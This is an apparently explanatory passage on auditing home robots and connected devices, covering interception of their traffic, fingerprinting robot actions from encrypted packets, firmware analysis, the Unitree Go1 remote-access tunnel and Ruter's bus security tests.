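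A weak certificate check is a serious flaw, because a criminal who can intercept the traffic can read the same payloads as the auditor. But it is also one of the few ways for an outsider to see what a device sends without opening it, so fixing the flaw protects the owner from eavesdroppers while making it harder for the owner to check on the maker. It also skews the evidence, since the payloads researchers can read come disproportionately from devices with poor security. A maker with better security could be collecting far more data without interception revealing it.

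Regulation is likely to intensify this conflict. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of connected products to design them securely and manage vulnerabilities throughout a product's life. *CERTIoT-6G* (Lempesis, Palmese and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that tests devices against such rules. One of its eight tests attempts to intercept a device's traffic, and the device passes only if it refuses the connection. In a first trial with a camera, a light and an environmental sensor, only the light failed. Fixing a light like this one would let it pass the test but would also prevent auditors from intercepting its traffic.

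The system also tests privacy by scanning payloads for personal details such as names and locations. The camera failed and the other two devices passed. The scan can find only details it can read, so a device that encrypts a household's conversations and sends all of them to its maker would pass. The test is therefore a reasonable check on what a device leaks to eavesdroppers, but a pass is not evidence that the maker collects little.

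Security and outside auditing need not conflict in principle. An owner who can install an extra trusted certificate on a device can read its traffic without weakening its protection against strangers. Mandalari and colleagues had no way to do this on the closed devices they tested, so it is up to makers to allow it. Otherwise, auditors need a probe inside the machine, like the one researchers used to examine the telemetry of Unitree's G1 humanoid.

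### What the gateway misses

A robot with its own mobile connection can bypass the gateway. Lempesis and colleagues therefore measured traffic inside the mobile network. Their devices connected to a 5G test network at Karlstad University in Sweden, which sent the traffic through an analysis computer before passing it on to the internet. Whoever runs the network can do this, but if a robot's maker has fitted a commercial operator's SIM card, the owner would need help from that operator, which may have no reason to give it.

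A device can also store data and send it later. If a robot films the kitchen at noon and uploads the video at three in the morning, nothing happening at the time of the upload would explain it. Long recordings help catch such delayed uploads. Jin and colleagues collected an average of about an hour and a quarter of traffic per device, not counting recordings made after firmware updates. That is enough to see what happens when someone switches on a lamp, but it would almost certainly miss a weekly upload. Lempesis and colleagues similarly warn that their compliance tests can produce misleading verdicts if they observe a device too briefly.

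A small volume of traffic can still carry sensitive information. In the successful tests by Mandalari and colleagues, unnecessary destinations received only 1,931 bytes of payload in total, but the researchers point out that even such small amounts can disclose that a device is present and which functions are in use. A robot with a capable model on board can also reduce an hour of video to a short description, such as "The owner is away until Sunday", which fits easily into a single packet.

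### What happens after the data arrive

Even a complete recording of a robot's network traffic doesn't show what happens to the data on the maker's server. In October 2026, TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* reported on an investigation by The Verge into Eiliko, a talking companion robot. The security researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all 68,000 or so robots in active use. More than 31,000 of the user profiles belonged to children. The maker's service had analysed the conversations and recorded people's ages, occupations, relationships and personality traits, including, in one profile, that a 52-year-old customer service worker felt isolated.

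A reporter at The Verge bought one of the robots and talked to it for ten minutes. When the reporter asked whether the toy shared what it heard, it answered, "Your secrets are safe with me." Azdoufal had a full transcript of the conversation within minutes.

Eiliko is an internet-connected toy that can store conversations on servers in China, so if the reporter had recorded its traffic, she or he could have expected to see data leaving the house during the conversation. But the recording would have looked the same whether the service deleted the conversation at once or added it to a profile that a stranger could read.

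Azdoufal also altered the toy's memory remotely, and it then called the reporter by the wrong name and insisted that the Earth was flat. An owner would quickly notice this in conversation, but it might not be visible in encrypted traffic, because a false statement and a true one can take up the same number of bytes.

Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a researcher who bought two Shark robot vacuums and used a flaw to gain remote control of the second. On models with the necessary hardware, the flaw also exposed the live camera, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. Over 24 hours, the researcher saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one region of the cloud service that Shark used. About 674,000 of them gave a reply associated with the command feature, though the researcher did not take control of those machines. Modern Robotics knows of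 no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

*DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access* (Tatar, 2026) reports a similar problem in thousands of another company's vacuums. The maker has since patched it.

Mirchandani (2026), in *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk*, traced the Shark flaw to the maker's cloud. The researcher recorded it as fixed on 20 July 2026. SharkNinja made the repair on its own servers, so owners did not have to install anything. A vacuum could therefore run the same software and contact the same servers on 19 July and 21 July, and its owner's router could log nearly identical traffic on both days, even though a stranger could have used its camera only on 19 July.

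## Inferring a robot's actions from encrypted traffic

Encryption scrambles the content of a message but barely changes its length and doesn't hide when the message was sent. If a controller tells a robot arm to move and then to close its gripper, anyone watching the connection sees two bursts of packets, each with its own sizes and spacing. If the arm produces a similar sequence whenever it picks up a cup, an eavesdropper who has seen that sequence before can guess what the arm is doing. Researchers call such a pattern a traffic fingerprint.

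### From labelled recordings to a guess

To build a classifier, researchers first record the robot's traffic while it performs known actions, and label each recording with the action. They reduce each recording to features, which are numbers such as the count of packets in each direction, the average time between packets or the sizes of the first 20 packets. A learning algorithm then looks for combinations of features that go with each label. Finally, the researchers test the classifier on recordings not used in training and count how often it identifies the correct action.

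A classifier's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of test. In a closed-world test, every action belongs to a list known in advance, so the classifier only has to choose among them. With four equally common actions, random guessing is right 25% of the time. In an open-world test, the robot may also do things that aren't on the list, and the classifier has to recognise that none of its labels fits. Most of the high scores come from closed-world tests, although real homes are open-world settings.

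### Two robot arms

In *Can You Still See Me?*, Shah, Ahmed and Nagaraja (2022) recorded the traffic between a laptop and a uARM Swift Pro, a robot arm that moves along three axes. The set-up imitated teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, but the researchers programmed the movements in advance. They encrypted the commands with TLS and sent them through an emulated network, where they could add delays or drop packets.

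The arm made seven kinds of movement: along each axis, along each pair of axes, and along all three at once. It exchanged about two packets a second with the laptop whichever movement it made, so counting packets could not distinguish the movements. The researchers therefore trained a small neural network on features such as packet lengths and round-trip times. It identified the movement correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Some movements were much harder to identify than others, and when the network answered "X and Y together", it was right only 21% of the time.

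Whole tasks were easier to recognise than single movements. The researchers identified 97% of pushing and pulling tasks, 88% of packing tasks and 84% of pick-and-place tasks. A task consists of several movements, so an eavesdropper can misread one or two and still recognise the sequence.

When Shah and colleagues delayed the traffic by 100 milliseconds, the network identified all seven movements perfectly, which is hard to believe. It also beat its original score when half of the packets went missing. They suggest that delays and losses made the timing of the movements more distinct, but a fixed delay contains no information about which way an arm moved. They treated each packet as a separate example and split the examples at random between training and testing, so packets from one recording could end up in both sets. The network may have learned to recognise the recording session instead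 of the movement, which could also have inflated the 60%.

*On the Feasibility of Fingerprinting Collaborative Robot Network Traffic* (Tang, Barradas and colleagues, 2023) kept whole recordings together, which makes its result more convincing. The researchers had a Kinova Gen3, a commercial arm used in healthcare and research, pick up and place an object, pour water, turn on a switch and press a key. They recorded each action 50 times, for a total of 200 recordings of 5 to 30 seconds each. They varied the speed, the positions of objects and the order of commands, so every recording followed a different path.

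They first tried four methods from website fingerprinting, which tries to identify the web page someone is loading over an encrypted connection. Two deep-learning methods scored 26.5% and 29%, barely better than guessing. Such methods usually need far more than the 50 examples of each action available here. Two older methods that rely on hand-picked statistics scored 69.5% and 71.5%.

Tang and colleagues did better by searching for individual commands. A command to move the arm in a straight line usually gets a longer reply from the robot, while a command to move the gripper produces packets of just over 100 bytes in each direction. Picking up and placing an object takes two bursts of gripper commands, one to grasp and one to release. Pressing a key is a quick tap, so two movement commands come close together.

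To find a known pattern x in the observed traffic y, they slide the pattern along the recording and calculate the correlation at each position:

r[m] = Σₙ x[n] · y[n + m]

Here x[n] is the pattern's value, such as a packet size, at time step n, and m is the pattern's shift in time steps. Suppose the pattern is 1, 3, 1 and the traffic is 0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0. At a shift of two, the pattern lines up exactly, and the sum is 1 + 9 + 1 = 11. At a shift of one or three, the sum is 6.

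A peak in r[m] means that the traffic starting at step m resembles the known command, so the controller probably sent that command then. But a run of unusually large packets also raises the sum, so the researchers counted a match for the gripper-speed command only if it lasted more than a second. For commands that occur only once, they used convolution, a closely related operation, and accepted matches above a set threshold.

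They then calculated how many matches each recording contained, how long the matches lasted and how far apart they were. They gave these figures and some general traffic statistics to XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees. It identified 97% of the actions correctly, or about 194 of the 200. Most of its mistakes were between similar actions, such as pouring water and placing an object, which both involve grasping and releasing.

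The researchers chose the threshold by comparing accuracies on these same recordings, so the 97% accuracy may be slightly overstated. A bigger limitation is that the test was closed-world, meaning the classifier would have given one of its four labels even to a recording of a different action, such as opening a drawer. The researchers also tested only one arm, on a reliable wired connection, and assumed that the eavesdropper owns an identical robot to practise on.

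### The same Roomba in two homes

A fingerprint is much more useful if it works somewhere other than where the researchers recorded it. Ulsmåg, Lin and Lee (2024), in *Investigating the Privacy Risk of Using Robot Vacuum Cleaners in Smart Environments*, tested this with an iRobot Roomba i7. They recorded six kinds of event ten times each in a home in Oslo, then reset the robot and repeated the recordings in a home in Drammen.

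In Oslo, the robot looked up the same two server names during every cleaning run, but not when someone only used the app or removed the dust bin. An observer could therefore tell that the robot was cleaning, but not what had started it. To tell the events apart, the researchers filtered out routine traffic, took the first 20 packet sizes of each recording, and looked for sizes that appeared together in all ten recordings of one event. The signature for removing the bin, for example, was a 186-byte packet from the robot and a 410-byte packet to it.

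They found nine signatures in Oslo and tried each on the 60 events they had recorded in Drammen. Five recognised nothing.

| Event | Recognised in the second home | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled cleaning | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Use of the app, looser signature | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Use of the app, stricter signature | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Removal of the bin | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Cleaning started by another smart device or service | 6 of 10 | 10 |
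| Cleaning started from the app, all three signatures | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Cleaning started with the button on the robot | 0 of 10 | 0 |

The packet sizes suggest why. All three signatures for starting a clean from the app relied on a 1,239-byte packet sent to the robot, whereas the corresponding packets in Drammen were between 869 and 1,200 bytes. Ulsmåg and colleagues don't explain the difference, but a message containing details of a particular home, such as its rooms, would vary in length. The stricter signature for using the app failed because it included a full-sized packet of 1,514 bytes sent to the robot, and none of the first 20 packets in the Drammen recordings of app use was an incoming packet of that size. When the researchers left that packet out, the signature worked every time.

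In Drammen, the button signature matched none of the ten presses of the robot's button. An auditor who finds no match for a signature from another home in a month of recordings has therefore learned very little about whether the event took place.

### Noisy Wi-Fi and a shared standard

Capturing traffic from outside the house is harder than copying it from a switch inside, as the Norwegian researchers did. In *WiFinger*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that even their best Wi-Fi receiver missed 15–20% of the data packets. Wi-Fi encryption also hides which packets are routine acknowledgements, so these clutter the recording.

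They dealt with this by allowing imperfect matches. They triggered each event 30 times and built its fingerprint from the packets that kept recurring. They then searched new traffic for those packets in the same order, ignoring any others in between. A match needed at least 60% of the fingerprint's packets, at roughly the right times.

Li and colleagues tested 31 events on ten devices, including a Xiaomi robot vacuum. They collected the fingerprints in a laboratory and tested them in a home. Their method detected 85% of events on average with almost no false alarms, while two earlier methods detected 49% and 46%. The harder tests excluded five events because their fingerprints were impossible to tell apart.

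The two earlier methods did much better when they only had to distinguish one kind of event from an idle device. In this easier test, they caught 96% and 92% of events, slightly more than WiFinger's 90%. Many published tests are easier still because researchers cut the traffic into clips that each contain one complete event, whereas an eavesdropper has a continuous stream and doesn't know where an event starts. Li and colleagues found that an earlier method scored much lower on a Google Home speaker when it had to process a continuous stream.

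Fingerprints can transfer more easily between devices whose makers follow the same standard. Matter, a standard launched in 2022, lets home devices from different companies work together. In *Things that Matter*, Schlett, Genge and Sciancalepore (2026) studied encrypted Matter traffic in an office with 14 devices, in a home and in simulation. They tested lights, locks, plugs and sensors, but no robots.

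Because Matter prescribes the structure of each message, the same command tends to have the same length across manufacturers. A command to a lock was 64 bytes long, while the on/off command shared by plugs and lights was 59. Using message lengths, directions and sequences, the researchers identified message types with 99.87% accuracy in one test. They identified the type of device in 88–100% of cases, depending on how varied the commands were. A light that someone only switches on and off, for example, looks like a plug.

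A one-byte difference in length could even reveal where a command came from. When the researchers changed a light's brightness, the command was 71 bytes long from one brand of controller and 70 from either of two others.

When the researchers removed half of the packets to simulate packet loss, the share of messages they identified fell from 99.5% to about 70%, but about 94% of the labels they assigned were still correct. The eavesdropper needs the local network's keys, unless its encryption is off. For this reason, the Connectivity Standards Alliance, which runs Matter, rated the problem medium severity. It told Schlett and colleagues that the leak was larger than it had expected and that it would consider varying packet sizes.

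### Changing the scene and watching the stream

All of these methods require a library of earlier recordings. An observer without one can instead change something in front of a camera and check whether the camera's encrypted traffic changes too.

This works because cameras compress video by sending a complete picture from time to time and, in between, mostly sending what has changed. A camera therefore sends more data when a person walks through a room than when the room is empty, and this difference remains after encryption.

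In *Game of Drones* (2018), Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues used this to find out what a drone was filming. They created a visible change at the target and looked for a matching change in the video stream from a DJI Mavic. If the stream changes too, the camera is probably pointing at the target. They demonstrated the method for a house and for a person, and report that it takes ten seconds. Other ways of detecting drones can show that one is nearby, but not whether its owner is taking a selfie or filming a neighbour's window. The review *SoK - Security and Privacy in the Age of Drones* (2019) points out that the method only works on drones that stream video over Wi-Fi and that an operator can get around it.

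*I Always Feel Like Somebody's Sensing Me!* (Singh, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to hidden sensors in places such as hotel rooms. Earlier methods flickered a lamp, which affects a camera but not a microphone or radar sensor. The paper's system, SnoopDog, instead uses the movement of the person who might be monitored. The person carries a phone or wearable that measures movement, while a laptop records how much encrypted data each nearby device sends.

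SnoopDog then applies a statistical test known as Granger causality. Let yₜ be the amount of data a device sends in period t, and xₜ the person's movement. The test first predicts yₜ from the device's own earlier traffic, and then adds the earlier movement:

yₜ = a₀ + a₁yₜ₋₁ + … + aₙyₜ₋ₙ + b₁xₜ₋₁ + … + bₘxₜ₋ₘ

If the movement terms improve the prediction, the device is probably sensing the person. Coincidence could also produce this result, so when a device looks suspicious, SnoopDog prompts the person to make a particular series of movements. An unrelated device's traffic is unlikely to match that series by chance.

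Singh and colleagues report that SnoopDog detected 95.2% of the devices observing the user, though another passage in the paper gives 96.6%. SnoopDog also identified the type of device every time. It can miss a sensor that stores its recordings instead of sending them immediately, and dummy traffic can mask a response.

Neither study tested a household robot, whose own movement would complicate the experiment. When the robot turns its head, the whole camera image changes even if nobody is in the room, so the test should be easier to interpret when the robot is standing still. A response in the traffic would then be good evidence that the robot is sending something that depends on what happens around it, which might be video or a short notice that it has detected motion. If there is no response, the robot may be processing its images on board or saving them for later.

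### Rare actions and false alarms

Whether 97% accuracy is enough to find an action depends on how rare the action is, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a robot performs 100,000 actions, of which 100 are of the kind an auditor is looking for. A classifier catches 97% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. It therefore raises 97 correct alarms and 2,997 false ones, so only about 3% of its alarms are right. (Tang and colleagues' 97% is a different figure, the share of all four actions that their classifier labelled correctly, and each of their actions made up a quarter of the test.)

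At least half of the alarms would be right only if the classifier wrongly flagged no more than about one in 1,000 of the other actions. The auditor could get nearly the same result by adding a second check with the classifier's existing error rates and accepting only actions that both flagged, which would leave about 94 correct alarms and 90 false ones. This works only if the two checks make independent mistakes. Two classifiers that analyze the same packets probably won't, but a classifier and a video camera might.

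The false alarms also make it hard to estimate how often the robot performs a given action. If the actual false-alarm rate were 2.9% instead of 3%, there would be about 100 fewer alarms, as many as the actions the auditor is trying to count. Two hundred test recordings are too few to measure the classifier's error rate that precisely.

Still, the classifier may be useful for narrowing a search. At a minute per alarm, an auditor with video of the robot could check all 3,094 alarms in about 52 hours and would find 97 of the 100 actions. Checking all 100,000 cases would take about 1,667 hours. The alarms become a problem when someone treats each one as a finding, for example in a complaint to a regulator.

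### What it costs to hide the rhythm

Engineers can protect a household from eavesdroppers by making different actions produce similar traffic. One way is padding, which adds meaningless bytes to packets. Another is traffic shaping, which changes when packets leave and may add dummy packets in the gaps.

Tang and colleagues tried both on their robot arm. They first padded every packet to a multiple of a fixed size, within the limit for a single packet. With multiples of 700 bytes, their classifier was still more than 80% accurate. At 800 bytes, accuracy was about 70%, and the robot was sending roughly eight times as much data as before. Accuracy fell to about 40% at 1,000 bytes. Padding caused no extra delay in their design, but it left the number and timing of the packets unchanged, and the classifier relied heavily on both.

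They then combined padding with a constant sending rate. The Kinova arm's control loop runs 1,000 times a second, so they limited the delay to a millisecond in their basic design and left a packet at its original size if splitting it would take longer. When they sent a packet every tenth of a millisecond, accuracy fell to about 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The remaining clue was probably how long each action took, which the defence didn't disguise.

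This protection added 478 times the bandwidth of the original traffic. The paper links that figure to sending a packet every ten milliseconds, but its other results suggest that it comes from the much faster rate. Tang and colleagues conclude that the overhead is impractical either way. At the slower rates they tried, they had to pad packets to 900 bytes to get accuracy below 40%.

Shah and colleagues tested Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from by passing it through several relays in equal-sized units. Tor reduced their success at recognising whole tasks from between 84% and 97% to between 45% and 51%. Most commands arrived within a second. That delay might be acceptable for a robot that carries boxes on request, but it is too long for a remote controller that has to correct the arm's grip many times a second.

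For small battery-powered devices, energy matters as well as bandwidth. Schlett and colleagues suggest that Matter devices could add random padding, but warn that sending the extra bytes would use more power.

Like strict certificate checks, padding and shaping make a robot harder for its owner to audit. If the robot sends data at the same rate all day, the owner will not see a rise in volume when it starts uploading video.

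### When the auditor owns the robot

Owning the robot removes several of the difficulties. Tang and colleagues have to assume that an eavesdropper has bought an identical arm, whereas an owner can collect labelled recordings from the robot being audited. The owner also has the Wi-Fi password and can record at the router, where few packets go missing. If a signature stops working after a software update or a move to another home, the owner can record the events again.

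An eavesdropper wants to know whether the robot is pouring water, but its owner can see that. The owner is more likely to want to know whether the robot's actions explain all of its traffic. If the robot uploads a large amount of data whenever guests arrive, a fingerprint might help the owner find other such uploads in months of recorded traffic, but it would not show what the robot uploaded or why.

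Fingerprints could in principle also help show whether a remote operator was steering the robot. An owner who has used a maker's remote-help service has examples of traffic from sessions known to involve an operator. But none of the robot studies described here tried to distinguish a human operator from a model in a data centre, whose traffic may look much the same. A classifier trained only on remote-help sessions and idle periods might just learn to detect whether the robot is busy.

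What an observer can infer also depends on where the robot's controller runs. In both arm studies, the controller sent every command to the robot over a network connection that the researchers were monitoring. When the policy runs on board, those commands can stay on the robot's internal wiring, leaving little control traffic to observe at the router.

If a policy is split between the robot and the cloud, the owner may be able to see from the traffic when the robot requests a new plan, but not the hundreds of joint targets it calculates onboard each second.

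Ulsmåg and colleagues could often tell from a Roomba's traffic that a scheduled clean had begun or that someone had opened the app, because those events involved the maker's cloud. Their traffic signatures did not show how the robot then moved or whether it got stuck.

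## What firmware shows and what it leaves out

A month of network recordings covers only what a robot did that month. Its firmware also contains instructions for things the robot hasn't done yet, such as obeying a server it has never contacted. An auditor who reads those instructions may find a remote-control function that doesn't appear in any recording because nobody has used it.

### Getting a copy and unpacking it

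Analysts work on an image, a file containing a copy of a device's software. *Hunting the Ghost* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways to obtain one: downloading it from the maker's website, reading it out of the device's hardware, or intercepting it during an update.

Downloading firmware is the easiest way to get it, but many makers don't allow it. *AutoFirm* (2024), a study of the software libraries inside connected devices, collected 6,901 firmware images from 21 makers and found no usable download service at 16 others. Where a service existed, 40% to 100% of downloads worked, depending on the maker.

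Copying the memory chip can fail without warning. In *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones* (2026), researchers copied the chips of three drone models. For one model, the copying tool reported success, but the copies had different hashes. (A hash is a short number calculated from a file, which in practice changes whenever the file does.) The copy chosen for analysis was mostly erased or unused memory, with no recognisable operating system. If an auditor had searched it for a video-upload function and found none, that would not have shown that the drone lacked one.

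The next step is to unpack the image. Dong and colleagues cite earlier work finding that about 86% of off-the-shelf firmware is based on Linux. A Linux image usually contains a compressed file system, which a tool can unpack into folders of programs, settings and web pages. Simpler chips often run one large program with no separate files. *SoK*, a review of firmware emulation by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes how makers strip the function names out of these programs and pack them in their own formats, sometimes with encryption. A robot may contain both kinds of firmware, with Linux on its main computer and a simpler program on a small chip at each joint. Surveys summarised in *Multi-LLM Energy Reasoning for Binary-Free Zero-Day IoT Detection* (2025) found no standard workflow for handling so many formats.

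### Listing the components

Most programs contain code that other people wrote. If a robot uses an old library version with a known security flaw, the robot may have that flaw too, so analysts try to list every component and its version in a software bill of materials (SBOM).

These lists tend to be incomplete. *Poking Around in the Dark* (Naiakshina, 2026) compared popular tools for making them and found that none covered all the ways a component can get into a product. Many of these tools read records that developers leave behind when they build a program, but firmware rarely contains those records.

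Other tools search the programs themselves for known components, but they can't report a component that is missing from their reference collection. To measure how serious this is, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RelicBOM*, selected 1,173 program files whose components were missing from the reference collections of two existing tools. One of those tools identified three components, and three other scanners found at most one. The researchers' own system uses a language model to suggest components from the readable text in a program, then checks each suggestion against the file. It identified 464, or 39.6%, but about a fifth of everything it reported was wrong. Some failures were unavoidable because 198 of the files contained no mention of the project they came from.

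A name in a program is also ambiguous. Yu and colleagues explain that it can refer to code inside the file, a library the file loads when it runs, a separate program, or a product the text mentions. Finding the name of a video-streaming library in a robot's firmware is therefore a good reason to look further, but it doesn't show that the robot streams video.

### Reading, running and comparing programs

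Static analysis means examining a program without running it. An analyst translates the machine code into a more readable form, then traces how the program handles data and which settings change its behaviour. Tools speed this up but can produce more false alarms. *A Review of IoT Firmware Vulnerabilities and Auditing Techniques* notes that makers can obstruct static analysis by encrypting or obscuring their code.

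Dong and colleagues used static analysis to search for hidden services, functions that a user following the manual would never see. Their tool finds the programs that respond to network requests and lists the commands each one accepts. Some programs store their commands in a table, where each row pairs a name such as "GetDeviceSettings" with the location of the code that carries it out. Commands that the maker's web pages never use are candidates for hidden services.

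An analyst can also run the firmware on an ordinary computer that imitates the device's hardware, a technique called emulation. This is difficult because firmware is written to work with the device's own sensors and chips. *FirmCure* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera whose software kept waiting for a missing file and continued once someone created it. The paper's system uses AI agents to diagnose and repair such problems, and it got network services to respond in 19 of 21 Linux images.

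Emulation works much less well for simpler chips. Li, Wang and colleagues used existing tools to try to "fuzz" 4,571 firmware images, which means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. At least one tool could do this for 1,580 images, or 34.5%. On average, the tests ran only 10% of the code in those images, and many of the reported crashes were false. If an emulated joint controller does nothing alarming in such a test, the auditor has learned almost nothing about the code that the test didn't run.

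The repairs also make the results harder to interpret. If an analyst bypasses a hardware check to keep a program running, the program's later behaviour shows what the code can do, but the real robot might have stopped at that check.

After an update, the analyst can compare the hashes of all the files in the old and new images, then examine the programs that changed. If only the menu translations have changed, findings about the old version probably still hold. A new policy file is a good reason to repeat the movement tests.

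### Capability, reachability and use

People often conflate three claims about firmware: that a capability exists, that it is reachable, and that it was used. Suppose an auditor finds code that can send a kitchen robot's camera images to a support desk. This shows that the capability exists. It is reachable if someone could make the code run on this robot as it is now set up, which may require an internet connection, a password and a server that responds. It was used if the code actually ran.

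A robot can only use a capability that exists and is reachable at the time. But a capability can exist without being reachable, or be reachable without being used. The code could be left over from debugging, and a setting may block it. Dong and colleagues make a related point, warning that a hidden service isn't necessarily a vulnerability.

Each claim also needs its own evidence. Static analysis can often establish that the firmware has a capability. To judge whether that capability is reachable, the auditor must also examine the settings and whatever is on the other end of the connection. Evidence that it was used, if any exists, is in logs and network recordings, so an image of freshly installed software can't show it.

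### The tunnel in the Go1

In March 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published an analysis of the Go1, a robot dog that the Chinese company Unitree released in 2021. CyberInsider reported that they combined firmware analysis with hands-on tests. They found the same remote-access program in all three versions of the robot, which cost between $2,500 and $8,500.

The program creates a tunnel by opening a connection from the robot to an outside service. Someone elsewhere can then send commands back through it, even if the owner's router blocks incoming connections. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the advisory from the group that registered the flaw, reports that the program normally started whenever the robot was switched on. The robot therefore had this capability, which Unitree does not dispute.

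According to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*, a person could reach the backdoor only if the robot detected an internet connection and had a certain setting enabled. AHA! adds that the person also needed a valid key for the tunnel service, but could then take complete control of the robot and reach other devices on its network. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that spying was easier, because anyone who found the web interface could see where the robots were and watch live video from those online without logging in.

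There is less evidence that anyone used the backdoor. OpenCVE's *Unitree Go1 Robot Dog Backdoor Control Channel* (2025), a public vulnerability record, lists exploitation only as "poc", or proof of concept. In TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, Unitree says that hackers illegally obtained the key and used it to control robots and view their video, but it doesn't make clear whether "hackers" means the two researchers or somebody else. None of this shows that Unitree ever spied on a customer. The firmware can't show whether it did, but the tunnel provider's connection records might.

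AHA! calls the tunnel an undocumented backdoor and classifies it as "hidden functionality", because the robot's documentation didn't mention it and owners had no say in whether it was there. Unitree calls it a vulnerability and blames the loss of the key on the third-party company that ran the service. It says a backdoor requires concealment and intent. It argues that owners could log in to the robot's computer and see the files, that a service agreement described the risks, and that the tunnel existed to demonstrate remote control. It adds that the Go1 is offline unless the customer connects it, that very few were online, and that its later robots never used this service.

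This disagreement is partly about definitions. The tunnel was hidden under the definition Dong and colleagues use, because an ordinary user doesn't browse through a robot's system folders. Unitree's account of its intentions is plausible, since many robots offer remote control, but it doesn't explain why the program started by default on robots whose owners never asked for the feature. Firmware analysis can't establish intent, because the same program could have served a product demonstration or a plan to keep secret access. It arguably matters more to owners that a company other than Unitree was issuing keys to their robots.

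The researchers had raised their suspicion with Unitree on Twitter in December 2023. Unitree changed the key on 24 March 2025 (AHA! dates the first fix to 23 March) and shut the service down on 29 March. If an owner did nothing, the tunnel program on the robot would have stayed the same, so an analyst comparing images from before and after the shutdown would have seen no change, although the tunnel was no longer reachable.

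### The image and the running robot

The Go1's tunnel was unusually easy to examine because the files were readable. Many makers encrypt their update files and keep the key inside the device, so an outsider can record an update's size and hash but can't read it. Copying the software from the robot's storage may help, unless the storage is encrypted too. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from the Czech research institute CIIRC, mentions that researchers found encrypted settings files on a later Unitree robot, the G1.

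Secure boot adds another barrier. The maker signs its software with a private key, and a chip in the robot checks the first program's signature before running it. Each program then checks the next. If every check works, the robot runs only software that the maker has approved. This protects the owner from criminals who alter the firmware, but it can also stop an auditor from installing a probe. An auditor also can't tell from secure boot which approved version is running, because the maker can sign many.

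Because makers can send different updates to different robots, the image on the website may be one that a particular robot has never run.

Some of the robot's logic may be on a server. The firmware might contain only code that sends a request to the server and carries out the reply, so an auditor can't tell from it what the server will send. But the firmware can show which commands the robot would accept and whether it checks them first. If a separate controller rejects every speed above half a metre a second, and the server can't change that limit, the server can't make the robot go faster. An auditor may also find code that recognises a test, as investigators did in Volkswagen's diesel cars, but only if that code is in the firmware image.

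### Attestation and reproducible builds

A robot with a suitable security chip can provide evidence of what it is running. While the robot starts up, each program calculates the hash of the next program before handing over to it, and sends that hash to a register in the chip. Software can't write a value of its choice into the register. It can only extend the value already there:

rₖ = H(rₖ₋₁ ‖ mₖ)

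Here mₖ is the hash of the k-th program, rₖ₋₁ is the register's previous value, ‖ joins the two end to end, and H is the hash function. The final value depends on every program and on their order, so software that starts later can't erase the record of an earlier program.

To check the robot, the auditor sends it a random number. The chip signs that number together with the register's value, using a private key that never leaves the chip. Because the number is new each time, the robot can't reuse an old answer.

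A valid answer proves that a chip with that key recorded this sequence of programs since the last start-up. It doesn't prove that the programs are harmless. It also doesn't cover files that nobody measured, which may include a policy loaded later, and it may not reveal a break-in that happened after the robot started. The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the small program that makes the first measurement. The auditor also needs an expected value to compare with the recorded one. This normally comes from the robot's maker, but an auditor with a readable image who knows what the robot measures can calculate it independently.

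Attestation does not show which source code the machine code was built from. A maker could show an inspector clean source code and ship a program built from something else. Reproducible builds address this problem. Compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files, because the compiler records details such as the time and the folder name. If engineers remove these differences, anyone with the source and the same tools can produce an identical file. If several people do this and their files match the one the maker ships, they have good evidence that the shipped file came from that source.

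Auditors who rebuild firmware from source still have to trust their tools. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source code. Rebuilding with an unrelated compiler can help expose such a backdoor. Somebody must also read the source, because if a backdoor is written there, the rebuilt firmware will contain it too and will still match the original.

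Few robot makers are likely to publish all their source code. A maker could instead let an independent laboratory inspect the code, build the program and publish its hash. Owners could then use attestation to check that their robots run that program, though they would have to trust the laboratory as well as the chip. The method is harder to apply to a trained policy, because repeating the training rarely produces identical weights. Training usually involves random choices, and when many processors share the work, they may add numbers in varying order.

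### Two buses, three claims

The distinction between capability, reachability and use also applies to Ruter's 2025 tests of a Yutong and a VDL bus. The Yutong bus has a capability in its mobile link to the battery and power controls. Ruter concluded that the maker could reach this link, but did not report that anyone had ever used it to stop a bus. The VDL bus lacks the capability because, as ScandAsia explains, someone has to connect to the bus physically to change its software.

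Ruter also mentions that experts found vulnerabilities outside the vehicles, in a Chinese software-update platform whose clients include Yutong. The platform's provider fixed them. Someone examining only the bus could have missed these vulnerabilities.

Yutong's strongest reply is that remote intervention is technically impossible, a position that EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* attributes to a report in The Straits Times. Engineers could test this claim, which would hold if some component between the mobile connection and the power controls blocked every command that could disable the bus. Yutong could support its case by letting outsiders examine that component's wiring and firmware. Meanwhile, the operator can reduce the risk with a firewall it controls, whether or not Yutong is right.

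In August, Viseth (2026) reported in *Ruter vil kjøpe flere busser fra Europa* that the test had also found that data meant for storage in Germany eventually reached China as well. If the data went through the German server first, a recording made at the bus would have shown only the German address.

Ruter claimed only that the maker could in theory stop the bus, but some newspapers took the test as proof that China could switch off Norwegian buses. magyarbusz.info's *Norway moves to curb the rise of Chinese buses* (2026) objects that the test did not prove any cyberattack or malicious intervention. The objection is fair, but an operator planning an evacuation still has reason to worry that the maker could stop a bus.

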